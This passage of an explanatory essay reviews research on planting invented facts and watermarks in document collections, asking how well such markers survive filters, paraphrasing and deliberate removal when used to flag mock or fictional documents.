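| Near-duplicate filter | Pass (highest similarity 0.29) | Pass (0.63) | Pass (0.48) |
| Adversarial filter | Fail | Fail | Pass |

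Only the invented fact passed all three filters. The random strings passed the exact-match filter because they were too short for it to catch. Both inserted marks passed the near-duplicate filter because the documents around them, about 300 words long on average, were all different. The longest phrase that the pie passages shared was "The Heritage Pie is a", which occurred five times.

All three filters depend on wording, and mostly on repeated wording. Copies of a random string must be identical to count as the same mark, because the string has no meaning, whereas a fact can be stated in 25 different wordings, which lets it pass the filters. If the researchers had planted one passage about the pie 25 times, the exact-match filter would presumably have deleted many of the copies, as it did with the template text. Models did memorise the pie less well from varied passages than from identical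 ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of passages grew.

The result for template text suggests that appended labels are easy to remove. If an AI system ended every mock document with the same sentence, one rule could delete that sentence from thousands of documents at once. Rewording the label each time would make it harder to filter out automatically, but no harder to delete by hand.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making a mark part of the content instead of attaching it, because the marks also differed in length, number and position. The evidence that the invented fact passes the adversarial filter is a set of plots in which its wording resembles the surrounding data, and Cui and colleagues describe that filter as a proof of concept. The models were small or had only a little extra training on the passages.

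More importantly for mock documents, nobody told a person or a model to remove the pie. Anyone who knew the name "Heritage Pie" could search for it and delete all 25 passages. The filters also look for repetition across a huge collection, but a mock letter may exist in only one copy.

### Facts that a second model rewrites

Other researchers plant invented facts in document collections that chatbots search before they answer. If someone copies a collection without permission, the owner can ask the copier's chatbot about the planted facts. This is closer to the case of a mock document, because a second model rewrites the facts before anyone reads them.

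In *RAG-WM*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted false relations between real things as marks, such as vitamin D "requires" Harbin, a city in China, and reported that the marks withstood paraphrasing. In *SentinelRAG*, Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead described things that don't exist, such as the "Cognate-Array Processor 7", in the style of the surrounding documents. They planted 50 marks of each kind in each of four collections, then tested whether a chatbot's answers still contained the facts after another model had paraphrased the text or software had translated it into Chinese and back. The table adds up their results for the four collections.

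| Facts found in the answers, out of 200 | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 181 | 153 | 151 |
| False relations between real things | 193 | 187 | 171 |

Most of the facts survived rewording, while word-choice watermarks in the same test mostly became undetectable. The absurd facts survived at least as well as the believable ones. GPT-5 judged that 85% of the false relations contradicted common knowledge, compared with 11% of the statements about invented things. A claim evidently doesn't have to be plausible to survive, which is encouraging for markers like the Resting Bridges Act.

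The false relations had some advantages, however. Their passages tended to repeat the claim several times, and the paraphrasing model only had to change the wording, not correct mistakes. Some of the matches were also probably coincidences, because chatbots that searched collections without any planted facts still gave matching answers up to 29% of the time.

### Editors who look for the facts

In *Who Stole Your Data?*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested acrostics, took facts from a wider body of related material and added them to documents where they didn't originally appear. These facts were out of place rather than strictly invented. The researchers also added a word-choice watermark. The copier either had a model rewrite the documents completely or had it look for facts that didn't fit their surroundings and avoid the documents that contained them.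 The researchers ran each test ten times with each of four models.

| Copied collections detected | Complete rewriting | Search for facts that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts only | 10 of 10 with every model | 4 to 8 of 10, depending on the model |
| Word-choice watermark only | 0 of 10 with three models, 4 of 10 with one | 10 of 10 with every model |
| Both | 10 of 10 with every model | 10 of 10 with every model |

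Although the model didn't know which facts the owner had planted, looking for misfits prevented detection in 20% to 60% of runs. The perfect score for the two marks together is less impressive than it looks, because the copier never combined rewriting everything with avoiding suspicious documents. Doing both would probably have reduced detection to about the level for planted facts alone.

Kwok and colleagues made their invented things harder to pick out by matching the style of the collection. Programs that search for statistical outliers caught at most 14% of them when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine documents. The strongest attack used a model that searched the web and had to ignore any claim it couldn't confirm there. This reduced the number of invented facts in the answers from 181 to 33 out of 200, and to none in one collection. But the model also refused to answer 42% to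 72% of ordinary questions, depending on the collection. Kwok and colleagues explain that it couldn't distinguish an invented fact from a real one that wasn't on the web.

### Ordinary to a filter, strange to a reader

Kwok and colleagues also prove a lower limit on what such a removal costs. In their set-up, the owner plants 50 facts and needs to find five of them to prove copying. A copier therefore has to delete at least 46, or 92%. Suppose the copier deletes documents by a rule based on measurable features, such as style or predictability. Let δ be the largest possible difference between the share of planted documents that such a rule deletes and the share of genuine ones. Then the copier loses at least

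0.92 − δ

of the genuine documents. Across their tests, δ ranged from 0.006 to 0.606. At the highest value, the copier has to lose at least 31% of the genuine documents, and the attack in question did remove enough planted facts to avoid detection, at a cost of 37%.

A fictionality marker needs a δ close to 1 so that readers can pick out the fictional element without suspecting genuine documents. Once δ reaches 0.92, the formula no longer guarantees that the copier loses anything. An editor can also find the fiction by the feature that lets readers recognise it, and GPT-5's verdicts give a rough idea of how easily. Used as a filter, that judge would remove about 85% of facts like the one about Harbin. It would also remove perhaps 11% of the genuine documents, since Kwok and colleagues found the invented things about as plausible as the original collections. They used the judge only to assess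 safety, so nobody has tested it as a filter.

Markers are also easier to remove from mock documents than from databases of real information. Someone who copies a medical database wants the real medicine in it, so deleting everything doubtful would risk losing information they need. The Ostrell Vale release contains no real information that a deceiver needs to keep, so a model can replace every name and unusual claim in it without working out which ones the author meant as markers.

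The pie's description is unremarkable enough to pass the filters, but a dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya would puzzle most cooks. It passes because the filters measure how often words occur together and how predictable they are, not whether the recipe makes sense. A model with some knowledge of desserts could detect the problem if asked to check. One generated passage even includes the remark that the combination "has puzzled many international visitors", so the best clue that the pie is invented reads as local colour.

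A single marker can be obvious to readers and survive a careless paraphrase, but an editor who is looking for it will probably find it. A visible marker is hard for that editor to remove only if it is part of the document's content, as an invented fact is.

### Using both kinds together

An author can put both conspicuous and inconspicuous markers in the same document. In the Ostrell Vale release, the Keeper of Spans alerts readers that the document is fictional, while Councillor Maud Fennimore could pass for a real person. An editor who removes the Keeper might leave the councillor in, especially when working by hand.

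The benefit is smaller than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where both marks served the documents' owner and either was enough. In a mock document, the two kinds of marker help different people. Once someone removes the Keeper, the councillor's name does not warn a resident who reads the release, and may even make it more convincing. The name helps a sceptic who looks her up, or a teacher who recognises her and can explain where the release came from. Inconspicuous markers are therefore more useful for refuting a fake than for preventing people from believing it.

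Invented facts could also show who leaked the document. Kwok and colleagues suggest using a different secret key for each recipient of a collection, so that each copy contains its own selection of invented facts. The organiser of a training exercise could do this by hand, giving each group a release that names a different invented councillor and keeping a list. If an altered copy turned up on Facebook with the name still in it, the organiser would know which group to ask.

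The inconspicuous details should be ones that nobody will act on. If the document gets out, readers cannot tell that these details are invented, and a plausible falsehood can spread as bixonimania did. A made-up councillor does little harm, but a made-up drug interaction in a mock hospital leaflet might lead someone to stop taking their medicine.
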